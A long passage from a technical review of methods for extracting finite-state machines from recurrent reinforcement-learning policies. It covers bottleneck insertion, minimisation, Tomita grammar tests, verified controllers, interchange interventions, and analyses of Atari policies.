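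If all the columns are identical, the observation never affects the next state, so the policy is open-loop. Minimisation then merges all the observation symbols into one, as it did in every Blind run.

If all the rows are identical, the next state depends only on the current observation. Each state has a fixed action, so the action also depends only on the observation, and the policy is reactive. Amnesia's table has this pattern.

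Tracker's table combines the two patterns. The four decision points have identical rows, and each of the other six rows has the same entry in every column. At a decision point, the mode that is ending makes no difference, and the policy needs its memory only to indicate that it is time to look.

Applying these rules before minimisation can mislead. The unminimised Blind tables had six to eight observation symbols because the feature layer still passed on information about the number, even though that information had no effect on the actions. Similarly, the Amnesia networks used six or seven hidden-state codes for four states, so some codes may have carried traces of earlier observations. Minimisation discards such traces if they don't affect behaviour. A test of memory use requires this, but minimisation can also merge states that have different meanings, as Danesh and colleagues point out.

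### A second test with known answers

The Tomita grammars are seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. Masaru Tomita published them in 1982, and they have become a standard test for methods that learn or extract finite-state machines. Koul and colleagues turned each grammar into a small environment. The agent receives a string one symbol at a time and earns a reward if it correctly accepts or rejects it at the last symbol.

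They trained GRUs with ten units by imitation, on strings of up to 50 symbols, half of which the grammar accepts. The observations are already discrete, so only the hidden state needed a bottleneck. The table shows the number of states before and after minimisation for bottlenecks of 8 and 16 units:

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | Smallest machine | 8 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 13 → 2 | 28 → 2 |
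| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 | 13 → 3 | 14 → 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 5 | 34 → 5 | 39 → 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 | 17 → 4 | 18 → 4 |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | 192 → **115** | 316 → 4 |
| 6 | number of 1s minus number of 0s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 100 → **12** | 518 → **11** |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of which may be missing | 5 | 25 → 5 | 107 → 5 |

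The paper names only grammar 6 as a failure, but grammar 5 also failed with the smaller bottleneck. The machine extracted for it had 115 states and classified 96% of strings correctly. The paper may omit this failure because its diagrams show only the 16-unit machines, where grammar 5 came out correctly. A conference poster by Koul and colleagues goes further, reporting exact solutions for the Tomita grammars without needing fine-tuning, but neither claim holds for grammars 5 and 6.

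The failures on the two grammars have different implications. The original network for grammar 6 was right on only 99 of 100 test strings, so it had not fully learned the rule. A correct extraction from that network should not produce the three-state machine, and the extra states may partly reflect the network's own mistakes. The network for grammar 5 got all 100 strings right, so the likelier culprit is the bottleneck. (A test of 100 strings can't establish perfection, though. A network that is wrong on 3% of strings would still pass it about one time in twenty.)

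Grammars 5 and 6 may also be hard because a machine for either one has to update a running count at every symbol, and no later symbol corrects a mistake in that count. In the other five grammars, a string can break the rule permanently, after which the machine only has to keep rejecting. A small rounding error therefore has more chances to cause mistakes in grammars 5 and 6, much as a lost count does in Blind.

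Across the 26 runs in the two tests, all 22 machines with a perfect score were exactly right, and all four with a lower score were wrong. This is expected because each behaviour has only one smallest Moore machine, apart from the names of its states, so a machine that always acts correctly must shrink to the known one. The difficult part is compressing the network's memory into codes without changing what the network does.

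A drop in performance after insertion is therefore a useful warning even when nobody knows the correct state machine. A researcher can compare the combined network with the original and distrust the number of states if the two behave differently.

### Clustering and queries

Researchers extracted state machines from recurrent networks long before anyone applied the idea to policies. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the classic method, state clustering, to work by Giles and others in 1991 and 1992. They ran a network on many strings, clustered similar hidden states, and treated each cluster as a machine state. This worked very well on simple artificial languages such as the Tomita grammars. Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly learns such a language must organise its hidden states to correspond to the language's machine.

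Clustering can give the extracted machine two transitions where it should have one, because two hidden states in the same cluster may move to different clusters when they receive the same symbol. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* deals with this by keeping the most common transition and splitting states to resolve conflicts. Bottleneck insertion, the method of Koul and colleagues, avoids the problem because the network begins each step from the code itself, so the same code and symbol always lead to the same next code.

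*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a different extraction method on networks trained on streaming parity, the task of tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The method starts with a separate state for every input sequence and merges states whose hidden vectors have become indistinguishable. Because merging compares hidden vectors while minimisation compares behaviour, a network could pass one test for a two-state solution and fail the other.

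Koul and colleagues argue that earlier methods produce a separate machine that is only a proxy for the network, while theirs puts the discrete parts inside the network. This is an advantage because it lets them test and fine-tune the result. But a network with bottlenecks isn't the original network either, especially after fine-tuning, so the two may still disagree.

Another approach is to ignore the hidden states and query the network. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav did this in 2017 with an algorithm called L*. It tests whether the network accepts particular strings and records the results in a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. If two beginnings give the same result for every ending tested so far, the algorithm treats them as the same state. It then constructs a state machine and searches for a string that the machine and the network classify differently.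 If it finds one, it adds rows or columns to the table and repeats the process.

Koul and colleagues objected that such methods would have to be extended to Moore machines before they could handle policies. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) makes that extension and applies it to transformers, which don't carry a recurrent hidden state. An MCE would present a further obstacle because its observations are real numbers, and no table can have a column for each. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, address this problem with an algorithm that handles very large or infinite alphabets and learns from recorded runs without making new queries. They, too, used the Tomita grammars to compare their algorithm with an existing method.

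### Extracting a controller in order to verify it

Later work has used bottleneck insertion for safety checking rather than explanation, because a small machine is much easier to check than a recurrent network. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, trained a recurrent policy for a known partially observable environment and extracted a finite-state controller from it. This controller is like a Moore machine, except that its action can also depend on the current observation and can be random. Because the controller fixes how every action is chosen, software can calculate the exact probability that the agent meets a requirement such as reaching a target without a collision.

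In one of their examples, three situations look the same to the agent. A controller that has one memory state and always goes up reaches the goal a third of the time. A controller with two memory states can go up first and then down, which meets the requirement of at least 90%.

If a controller fails the check, the software identifies the situations responsible. The researchers then look at how random the controller's choices are in those situations. If the choices are close to random, the network probably hasn't had enough training on those situations, so the researchers train it on them further. Otherwise, they allow the controller more memory.

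The 2020 paper includes a small test with a known answer. In its simplest maze, where the agent can detect only the walls next to it, an optimal policy needs two memory states. The extracted controller also had two, but it took an average of 4.33 steps to reach the goal, compared with an optimum of 4.30. Matching the number of states therefore doesn't guarantee that the extracted controller is the optimal one.

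In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021), Carr, Jansen and Topcu extended the method to environments with millions of states. On a 5 × 5 grid with a moving obstacle, their controller had a verified 95% chance of reaching the target safely, while PRISM-POMDP, an established solver, ran out of memory. They note that the guarantee applies to the controller and does not directly carry over to the network. This does not matter for their purpose, because they can use the controller and discard the network. The result shows that the extracted machine is good at the task, but not that it describes the network correctly. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) uses QBNs in a similar way for environments whose probabilities are uncertain.

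In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extract controllers without access to the network's internals. One method collects the observations and actions from many runs into a tree and merges branches whose futures look similar. The other trains a new network, designed to be readable as a controller, to imitate the original.

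Hudák and colleagues chose Mealy machines, which attach actions to arrows instead of states, because they need fewer states than Moore machines. We can work out the difference for the Mode Counter Environment. Amnesia shrinks from four states to one, since each action can follow directly from the observation. Blind still needs ten. Tracker shrinks from ten to seven, because its four decision points become a single "time to look" state. A policy that needs no memory has exactly one state as a Mealy machine, so the number of states is a better guide to memory than in a Moore machine.

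### From test scores to proofs

Koul and colleagues checked their machines against diagrams small enough to compare by eye. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted controllers for much harder tasks and proved the controllers equivalent to the known machines.

Their agent moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For each task, the researchers designed an expert machine by hand, including machines for addition and multiplication as taught in school. One machine has 15 states and can simulate any Turing machine, so it can carry out any computation if the grid holds a suitable program. The networks learned to imitate each expert from records of what it observed and did, without access to its internal states. For binary addition, 25 such records with numbers of up to three digits were enough for a network to add 5,000-digit numbers,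 the longest tested.

The networks in question, differentiable finite-state transducers, have a structure that makes extraction easy. Each input symbol x has its own matrix A[x], and the hidden state changes by simple multiplication:

h(t) = A[x(t)] · h(t−1)

In one version, every column of A[x] is a probability distribution over next states. Choosing the most probable next state in each column gives an extracted machine with a complete transition table, without clustering or bottlenecks.

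Papazov and colleagues proved that the extracted controllers are correct for inputs of any length, which no number of test episodes could establish. The proofs cover only controllers extracted from networks with a special architecture, although the researchers also trained ordinary recurrent networks and GRUs, which handled much longer binary arithmetic than they had trained on. Even for the specially structured networks, the proof that the trained network always behaves like its extracted controller depends on further assumptions, which the researchers support with experiments.

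## What does an exact match with the known machine prove?

An exact match is good evidence that an extraction method has preserved a policy's behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how the network works inside. If an extracted machine plays a Mode Counter Environment perfectly, minimisation must turn it into the ground-truth machine, regardless of how the network stores its memory.

### Why every perfect player shrinks to the same machine

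The smallest machine with a given behaviour is unique except for the names of its states. This follows from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s for machines that accept or reject strings, and the idea carries over to Moore machines. If the correct actions after two histories of observations are the same from now on, whatever observations follow, a machine can be in the same state after both. If some continuation calls for different actions, the machine must be in different states after the two histories, or it will choose a wrong action after one of them. Grouping all possible histories in this way gives exactly the states of the smallest machine, and any larger machine with the same behaviour reduces to it by merging states.

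This argument needs only a complete description of the policy's behaviour and doesn't refer to a network. The Mode Counter Environment provides that description. Each step has a single correct action, so all perfect policies act alike. In Amnesia, Blind and Tracker, any sequence of numbers can also occur, so perfect play determines what the policy does for every sequence.

Three networks could play Blind perfectly while storing different things. One stores its position in the ten-step cycle. Another stores the mode and, separately, the number of steps left in it. The third stores its position in the cycle and the quarter that the latest number fell in, although it never acts on the quarter. Before minimisation, the third network could produce 40 states, four for each step of the cycle. After minimisation, all three produce the same loop of ten states with one observation symbol.

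Something similar happened in the real Blind runs, which had six to eight observation symbols before minimisation and one afterwards. The observations in Blind are noise, and a policy whose actions varied with noise would sometimes be wrong, so minimisation had to leave a single symbol once the score was perfect. A researcher could have predicted this from the rules and the score without extracting anything, which is why the single symbol shouldn't be treated as a discovery that the network ignores its observations.

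A method could even pass this test without examining the network's internals. Hudák and colleagues' technique builds a controller from recorded observations and actions, and with enough recordings it would produce the same machine. Passing therefore can't show that a method interprets hidden states correctly.

### What the match is still good for

The theorem applies only to a machine that already behaves correctly, and producing one is difficult. The method of Koul and colleagues failed to do so in four of 26 runs. If the rounding is too coarse, or the software merges states it should keep apart, the machine will be wrong, and comparing it with the known one exposes the error.

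The match also shows that the method can return a negative answer, as it did for memory in Amnesia and observations in Blind. Counting states or unminimised symbols would have given the wrong answer in both cases.

A correct minimal machine is enough for questions that are only about behaviour. For example, it can be used to determine, for every possible history, whether a policy would have acted differently if an earlier observation had been different. The answer is the same for two networks that behave identically but count in different ways, as it should be. The machine is not enough to determine what the hidden state contains, or which part of it to change in order to change the policy's behaviour.

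### When the table has gaps

The uniqueness argument needs a table with an entry for every combination of state and observation symbol. Suppose instead that a game shows four frames, o1 to o4, over and over in the same order, and that a network responds with the actions a, a, b, b. If the network has a separate code for each point in the cycle, the records fill only four of the sixteen cells:

| Current state (its action) | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 |
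|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (a) | ? | s2 | ? | ? |
| s2 (a) | ? | ? | s3 | ? |
| s3 (b) | ? | ? | ? | s4 |
| s4 (b) | s1 | ? | ? | ? |

A reactive machine with two states fits these records perfectly by choosing a after o1 or o2, and b after o3 or o4. An open-loop machine with four states fits equally well by ignoring the observations and stepping through a, a, b, b. So does a two-state machine that needs both memory and observations. It switches to the other action when it receives o1 or o3, and repeats its last action when it receives o2 or o4.

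No amount of ordinary play can separate these machines. Showing the frames out of order can:

| Frames shown, starting from s4 | Last action: reactive | Last action: open-loop | Last action: switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, o1 | a | a | b |
| o1, o2, o2 | a | b | a |

The network has never met these sequences, though, and it may respond in a way that fits none of the three machines.

Paull and Unger's procedure for incomplete tables lets two states merge if they have the same action and no recorded input leads them to states that can't merge. In a complete table, if s can merge with t, and t with u, then s can merge with u, so the states fall into separate groups. This can fail when the table has gaps. Suppose that s, t and u have the same action, but some input leads s and u to states with different actions. If that input never occurred in t, then t can merge with either s or u, but s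 and u can't merge with each other. There may then be several smallest machines, and the software has to pick one.

In the four-frame example, the resulting machine depends on whether the procedure merges states or observation symbols first. Merging states first leaves two states, and the machine's changes of action must then depend on the frames. Merging observation symbols first leaves one symbol, after which s1 and s2 can no longer merge because their next actions differ. The result is the four-state open-loop machine. A procedure that minimizes the number of states first therefore tends to produce machines that depend on observations.

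This happens with trained networks too. Danesh and colleagues list a machine for the Atari game Boxing with 1,274 states, 1,270 observation symbols and no decision points, which makes it open-loop. The minimal version has 19 states, all of them decision points. One of their Pong machines went from no decision points to three after minimisation. Minimisation preserved everything in the records, but it filled the gaps in a way that made the policy appear to rely on its observations.

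The MCE instances are a poor test of this weakness because their random numbers fill the table. A variant of Blind could expose it by repeating the same ten distinct numbers in every cycle. A policy could then play perfectly either by counting or by recognising the numbers. Records of ordinary play would not show which it did, so the correct output for an extraction method would be that the records are inconclusive.

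### Does the method find structure or create it?

An extracted machine can also match the known one because the extraction method added the structure itself. Fine-tuning is the most obvious way this could happen. It rewards correct play in an MCE, so it could in principle teach a discrete network the game whatever the original network's memory looked like.

The results of Koul and colleagues reduce this worry but do not remove it. Of their 22 exact matches, 15 came from networks that needed no fine-tuning: one for Amnesia, three for Blind and eleven for the Tomita grammars. However, all three correct machines for Tracker, the only instance that requires memory and observations together, came after fine-tuning. The researchers found it hard to train discrete networks from scratch on non-trivial tasks and never managed it for Atari. Fine-tuning is therefore less likely to have created the structure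 in hard tasks than in easy ones like these. One could test this directly by putting the bottlenecks into a network with random weights and fine-tuning it on the same records. If this also produced Tracker's ten states, the original match would be poor evidence about the trained network.

A flexible encoder raises a similar problem, which researchers have studied most closely in work on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network's internal states has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables. The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, copy the part of its internal state that supposedly holds a variable, and insert it into a run on another input. They then check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same exchange. The share of outputs that match is the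 interchange intervention accuracy.

To locate the variable, researchers train an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the internal state h as a list of coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The exchange is then

h(new) = φ⁻¹( coordinates of the variable from φ(h(source)), all others from φ(h(target)) )

What an exact match proves depends on how complicated φ is allowed to be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on φ, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, that the possible inputs are countable, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers. The map in the proof uses complete knowledge of the network and its hidden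 states, which they describe as a form of extreme overfitting.

In practice the problem goes further than the theorem. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm they tried to match to the models first determines the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, it reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors, a random network reached over 80%. The researchers measured accuracy on examples the map hadn't been trained on, so held-out data alone is not a sufficient safeguard. However, one algorithm that copied the first vector stayed near 50%, apparently because the map was too small.

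A QBN is less exposed to this problem than an alignment map because it learns to reconstruct the hidden state without using the ground-truth machine. Fine-tuning, however, uses the correct actions, so a fine-tuned QBN needs the same kind of random-network comparison as an alignment map.

Restricting the map to linear functions helps, but it may not single out one algorithm. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to receive up to 20 symbols and then produce the same number. One program that does this counts up and then back down to zero, while another keeps two counts and stops when they are equal. In one version of the task, both programs fitted the GRUs with an accuracy above 95% under a general linear map, because a linear map can compute the first program's count by subtracting one of the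 second program's counts from the other. A stricter map, which only allows rotations and reflections, fitted neither program well in that version. In another version, it fitted the program that counts up and down better.

Even when researchers can check every possibility, they may find many explanations that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested two rival algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to map one or the other onto the network. They also searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and found 85, each with about 536 consistent interpretations on average. In a larger set of networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping between an algorithm and the network.

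These results are consistent with the uniqueness of the smallest Moore machine. The machine is unique because it describes only behaviour, whereas a mechanistic explanation also has to identify the intermediate steps and where the network carries them out. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a network. Given their results, understanding how the network works requires stricter criteria, since preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

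They also found fewer competing explanations when a network had to compute several functions at once, up to about four. A test environment that makes a policy use the same memory in several ways might therefore leave fewer explanations to choose between. Another option is to compare networks directly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm for estimating whether two models share an interpretation without interpreting either one. Two networks that play Blind by different methods but reduce to the same machine would be a natural test.

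### Swapping hidden states between runs

A more demanding test for Tracker could use interchange interventions. In mode 4, which lasts four steps, a network that has just acted at count 0 should ignore the next three numbers and use the fourth. At count 2, it should ignore one number and use the second. If a researcher copies the hidden state from count 2 of one run into another run at count 0, the network should then use the second number instead of the fourth.

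With lifespans of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ground-truth machine predicts every action after the swap. Here the researcher replaces the hidden state immediately after the action at step 0:

| Step | Observation | State and action without the swap | State and action with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | (4, 0), action 4 | (4, 0), action 4; state then becomes (4, 2) |
| 1 | 0.33 | (4, 1), action 4 | (4, 3), action 4 |
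| 2 | 0.10 | (4, 2), action 4 | (1, 0), action 1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | (4, 3), action 4 | (3, 0), action 3 |
| 4 | 0.44 | (2, 0), action 2 | (3, 1), action 3 |

After the swap, the network should respond to 0.10 as if it signaled mode 1, although the number is noise. As a control, exchanging the hidden states of two runs that are both at (4, 0) should leave every later action unchanged, however different their earlier observations were.

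The state-swap test is less independent of behaviour than it seems. A GRU carries the past forward only through its hidden state, so after the whole state is swapped, the network acts exactly as if it had seen the donor run's history followed by the recipient run's observations. In Tracker, this spliced sequence could occur in an ordinary episode, so a network that plays every episode perfectly must pass.

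Swapping whole states is still useful for checking whether the states that the method merged are interchangeable in the original network, before any bottlenecks or fine-tuning. A swap is more informative in an environment with little variety, because it splices together a history that may never occur in normal play. In the four-frame game, a swap has the same effect as showing the frames out of order.

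To learn about the mechanism, a researcher has to swap part of the state. Suppose a Tracker network stores the mode and a count separately, and the researcher copies only the count from a run at (3, 1) into a run at (4, 0). If the network counts the steps since the mode began, it should behave as if it were at (4, 1) and consult the third number from now. If it counts the steps left, the copied count means one more step remains, so the network should behave as if it were at (4, 2) and consult the second number from now. The swap distinguishes these two networks even though they have the same ground-truth machine. If a network stores the ten situations as ten unrelated patterns, there is no separate count to copy.

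The choice of alignment map matters here too. The number of steps left in a mode equals its lifespan minus one, minus the number of steps since it began. If the network has a separate coordinate for each mode, a general linear map can calculate either count from the other, so both predictions could succeed in the same network. Grant and colleagues met the same ambiguity with their counting programs. Their stricter map would reduce it, and a comparison with random networks would show how much of the success was due to the map.

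### Swaps in trained policies

Koul and colleagues did not report swaps of this kind for their Mode Counter networks, but researchers have run very similar tests on other policies with memory.

In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that keeps up to 32 recent steps in a buffer. Whenever the buffer fills, the policy rewrites a small summary of everything so far and empties the buffer. At one such moment, when the summary was the policy's only record of earlier steps, the researchers replaced it with a summary from a different task.

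In one task, the policy sees 104 cards from four categories and must repeatedly report how many cards of a given category have appeared. After the swap, it answered with the counts implied by the donor's summary until the summary was next rewritten. In another task, the agent searches a dark room for a key and a door over repeated attempts. On its next attempt after the swap, it went to the location of the donor's key far more often than it did with its own summary or an empty one. The comparison with an empty summary separates the effect of the donor's information from the effect of merely disrupting the policy's memory.

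A change in behaviour after a swap does not show that memory guides a policy's choices. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) gave robot policies two different histories that led to an identical present. In one task, the robot has to return a block to the tray it came from when both candidate trays are empty. Changing the history changed the robot's movements in all 64 pairs of cases. The robot headed for the correct tray 73% of the time, but it did so for both histories in every repetition in only 20 pairs. In a later decision from another task, the movements changed in all 24 pairs, but the robot's choice of target never did. A test that checked only for a difference would have reported a successful use of memory.

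Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the control swap in which they varied an irrelevant detail of the history, which of two detours the robot had taken. The rate of correct choices was 75.3% for one detour and 75.7% for the other. Replacing the stored history had a stronger effect during actual operation than in the frozen comparisons. In all 48 continuations for each of two policies, the robot committed to the target that the donor's history indicated.

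*MemJev* (2026) also includes a swap in its tests of a robot policy's recurrent state, along with clearing the state and blocking new frames from entering it. Grant and colleagues came closest to the proposed swap of a count alone. They exchanged counts inside GRUs and LSTMs, another common type of recurrent network, but these networks predicted sequences rather than choosing actions for reward. They also found that choosing what to swap by eye can be unreliable. In one LSTM, the activity of two units closely followed the count, but exchanging those units produced the predicted behaviour only 40% of the time.

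### Networks with a known mechanism

To test claims about mechanisms, researchers need networks whose internal steps they know, such as compiled ones. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) turns human-written code into a transformer. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, uses transformers that are closer to ordinary networks. They are trained on a task while interchange interventions push their internal variables to match those of a chosen program.

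Both use transformers, but the idea would also apply to recurrent policies. For Tracker, a designer could set the weights of two networks by hand so that one counts up and the other counts down. State-machine extraction would correctly return the same ten states for both. A method meant to describe the mechanism would have to tell the two networks apart.

Zhang and colleagues used a simple version of this idea to calibrate their own test. A controller they had designed to follow the relevant history received the highest possible score on all 48 pairs. When they used the same action for both histories, so that memory could make no difference, the score was zero.

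Interchange interventions can confirm that the intended program fits a network, but Méloux and colleagues found that a different program may fit the same network perfectly. Scoring methods only against the intended program would then penalize a method that reported the other one, even though both programs pass the same test.

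## What did the same method find in Atari games, and could it be checked?

Koul and colleagues also extracted machines for six Atari games, where nobody knew what memory the policies used. They concluded that their Pong policy needed no memory and that their Bowling and Freeway policies ignored the screen. In 2021 Danesh and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, reduced a Pong policy to one that also ignores the screen. Both results can be right about what a perfect score requires, because the games are deterministic, but neither establishes what the networks relied on.

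### Six games without a known answer

Each network received one image at a time, shrunk to 80 × 80 grey pixels, and passed it through four image-processing layers into a GRU with 32 units. The researchers trained the networks by reinforcement learning because they had no known optimal policy to imitate. To give the bottlenecks varied examples, they recorded games in which the policy played normally for a random number of steps and then made random moves 30% of the time.

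They tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes for each game. The last column of the table gives their reading of the machines:

| Game | Score of network → with bottlenecks | States before → after minimisation | Symbols before → after minimisation | Policy relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → 21 | 373–383 → 3–4 | 371–374 → 10–12 | observations |
| Freeway | 21 → 21 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | neither: one fixed action |
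| Bowling | 60 → 60 | 26–49 → 24–33 | 1 → 1 | memory |
| Boxing | 100 → 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 → 13–14 | 1,167–2,605 → 79–119 | both |
| Breakout | 773 → 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 → 8–11 | 1,514–1,874 → 27–30 | both |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 → 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 → 6–12 | 1,457–1,921 → 27–35 | both |

In Freeway, the simplest case, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the policy always pressed Up. The researchers note that anyone could have seen this from the list of actions. The strategy is also mediocre, since DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 30.3 in their comparison. The machine for Bowling goes through an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, which is hard to spot by watching the game.

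Both games had only one observation symbol even before minimisation. The bottleneck gave every frame the same code, so the GRU received the same input at every step, and the network still scored as well as before without any fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the score doesn't depend on the screen, but weaker evidence that the original network ignored the screen, because the network's features may have varied in ways that the bottleneck discarded.

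In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The original network did this, but the network with bottlenecks lost this behavior and waited until the game timed out. The researchers traced the lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders to bottlenecks that reconstructed rare parts of the game badly. An autoencoder learns to keep its average error low, so it can fail on a rare moment even when half the score depends on it.

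Pong gave the most striking result. One of its machines had three states, one for each action, and ten observation symbols. Each symbol always led to the same state, whatever state the machine was in before. By the rules that work for Amnesia, this is a reactive policy. A still image doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so one might expect a perfect player to need memory.

### Starting from the large machine

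Danesh and colleagues found minimal machines hard to interpret because minimisation merges moments that have nothing in common for a human player. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, four frames led out of the same decision point. One came from early in the game, one from a quiet moment in the middle, one from a moment when a ghost was very close, and one from near the end. The researchers therefore went back to the unminimised machine and used four reductions that simplify the drawing without changing the machine's behaviour:

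- They replace a chain of states that each have only one successor with a single arrow, labelled with the length of the chain.
- They unroll loops that the machine goes around only once per visit, since these look like decisions but aren't.
- They combine parallel arrows between the same two states into one, labelled with the number of observation symbols.
- They replace the start and end of the game, where actions have no effect, with a single arrow. A person has to mark where these phases begin and end.

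The drawing that remains consists mostly of decision points. One Bowling machine had 630 states, of which only five were decision points.

The next step is to find out what in the image determines the choice at a decision point. For this the researchers developed a form of attribution called differential attention. It takes two frames, o₁ and o₂, that lead from the same decision point to different states, and looks for units in the observation bottleneck whose rounded values differ between them. Let f be the value of one such unit just before rounding. The score of pixel i is then

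S_i = (o₁,i − o₂,i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂o_i (o₂ + α(o₁ − o₂)) dα

The calculation gradually turns the second frame into the first and adds up how much each pixel contributes to the change in f. It uses the formula of Integrated Gradients, a 2017 attribution method that normally compares an image with a blank or noisy one. Here the baseline is the other frame, so the pixel scores add up to f(o₁) − f(o₂). If the unit's value is 0.9 for the first frame and 0.1 for the second, the scores add up to 0.8. The final map averages the size of the scores over all the units that differ.

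Differential attention shows which pixels the choice depends on, but not whether the choice matters. To test that, the researchers used functional pruning, which works as follows:

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch at each decision point.
2. Remove the least frequent branch at a decision point. Whenever the machine would have taken it, force it to take the most frequent branch instead.
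3. Play the game with the altered machine. If the score falls by more than a set tolerance, put the branch back. Otherwise, remove it for good.
4. Repeat with the other branches and decision points.

If no decision points remain after pruning, the machine plays a fixed sequence of actions. The researchers then call the original policy a "pruned open-loop policy," even if it responded to observations before pruning.

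### Odd and even rounds in Pong

One of the Pong machines had 384 states and 369 observation symbols. The policy won every point with the same kind of shot, though its moves varied slightly. After the reductions, a single decision point remained. The machine reached it once in every round and then entered one of three loops.

Two frames that led into different loops were almost identical. Differential attention gave the highest scores to the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles. Someone who saw only this map could easily have concluded that the policy was tracking the ball to hit it.

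A closer look showed that the ball starts in a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and that the policy used this difference to choose its loop, which accounts for two of the three loops. Pruning then removed all branches but one, leaving a machine with 271 states and no decision points. This machine still won 21–0, so the same sequence of moves evidently works in both odd and even rounds. The policy had relied on a difference that did not affect the result.

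The other games gave similar results. In Ms. Pac-Man, every branch in the machine could be removed, and the score rose by 20 points. The attention scores at one decision point had still picked out places that showed whether Pac-Man or a ghost was present, which looks like sensible play.

The researchers applied the method to seven Atari games and three control tasks, with two pairs of bottleneck sizes for each:

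| Task | Decision points, smaller bottlenecks | Decision points, larger bottlenecks | Score before → after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 60 → 60 |
| Boxing | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout | 4 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 404 → 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 → 0 | 34 → 0 | 3,060 → 3,060 and 3,080 |
| Pong | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 21 → 21 |
| Seaquest | 46 → 0 | 18 → 0 | 2,580 → 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 102 → 0 | 35 → 0 | 1,820 → 1,820 |
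| CartPole | 6 → 2 | 7 → 2 | 500 → 500 |
| Acrobot | 9 → 2 | 79 → 2 | −77.1 → −80.7 and −79.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 → 184 | 249 → 230 | 180.4 → 172.2; 204.9 → 197.3 |

Some details in the paper are inconsistent. According to the text, only Boxing was open-loop before pruning, but one of the Pong machines was too. The paper also reports 79 decision points among 42 states for the larger Acrobot machine, which is impossible, so the two numbers may have been swapped.

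All seven Atari policies ended up with no decision points and no loss of score. The researchers repeated the experiments with networks trained by R2D2, a newer algorithm that scored far higher in several games, reaching about 52,000 in Space Invaders. The machines from these networks also ended up with no decision points.

### Reactive or open-loop?

The two papers seem to contradict each other about Pong:

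| | Koul and colleagues | Danesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted machine | 373–383 states | 383 or 384 states |
| How they simplified it | minimisation | reductions and pruning |
| What the action depends on | the current frame | the position in a fixed sequence |
| Score of the simplified machine | 21 | 21 |
| What perfect play can do without | memory | observations |

The papers trained separate networks, which can explain at most part of the disagreement. The image-processing layers differed slightly, and the Breakout policies scored 773 in one paper and 404 in the other, so the Pong networks may have worked differently too. But Danesh and colleagues also minimised their own Pong machines and got three or four states, all of them decision points, and 10 or 12 observation symbols, much like the machines in the earlier paper. Minimisation and pruning therefore supported opposite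 conclusions even for the same network.

The reason is that either option works in this game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that nearly every Atari game in the standard test collection begins in the same state, and that the same actions always have the same outcome. A fixed policy therefore plays the same game every time. In Pong, the extracted machines had almost as many observation symbols as states, so both the current frame and the hidden state could usually identify the exact moment in the game, and a policy could use either to choose the right move. This also explains how a reactive policy can play perfectly without knowing which way the ball is moving, because it only has to recognise a frame from a game that never changes.

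The three-state machine won 21–0 using only the current frame, and the pruned machine won by the same score using only its place in a sequence, so either kind of policy is good enough. The records cannot show which kind the original network used, because different machines can fit a table with gaps. Here the table for a machine with 380 states and 374 symbols has about 142,000 cells, and a game that always runs the same way can fill only a small share of them.

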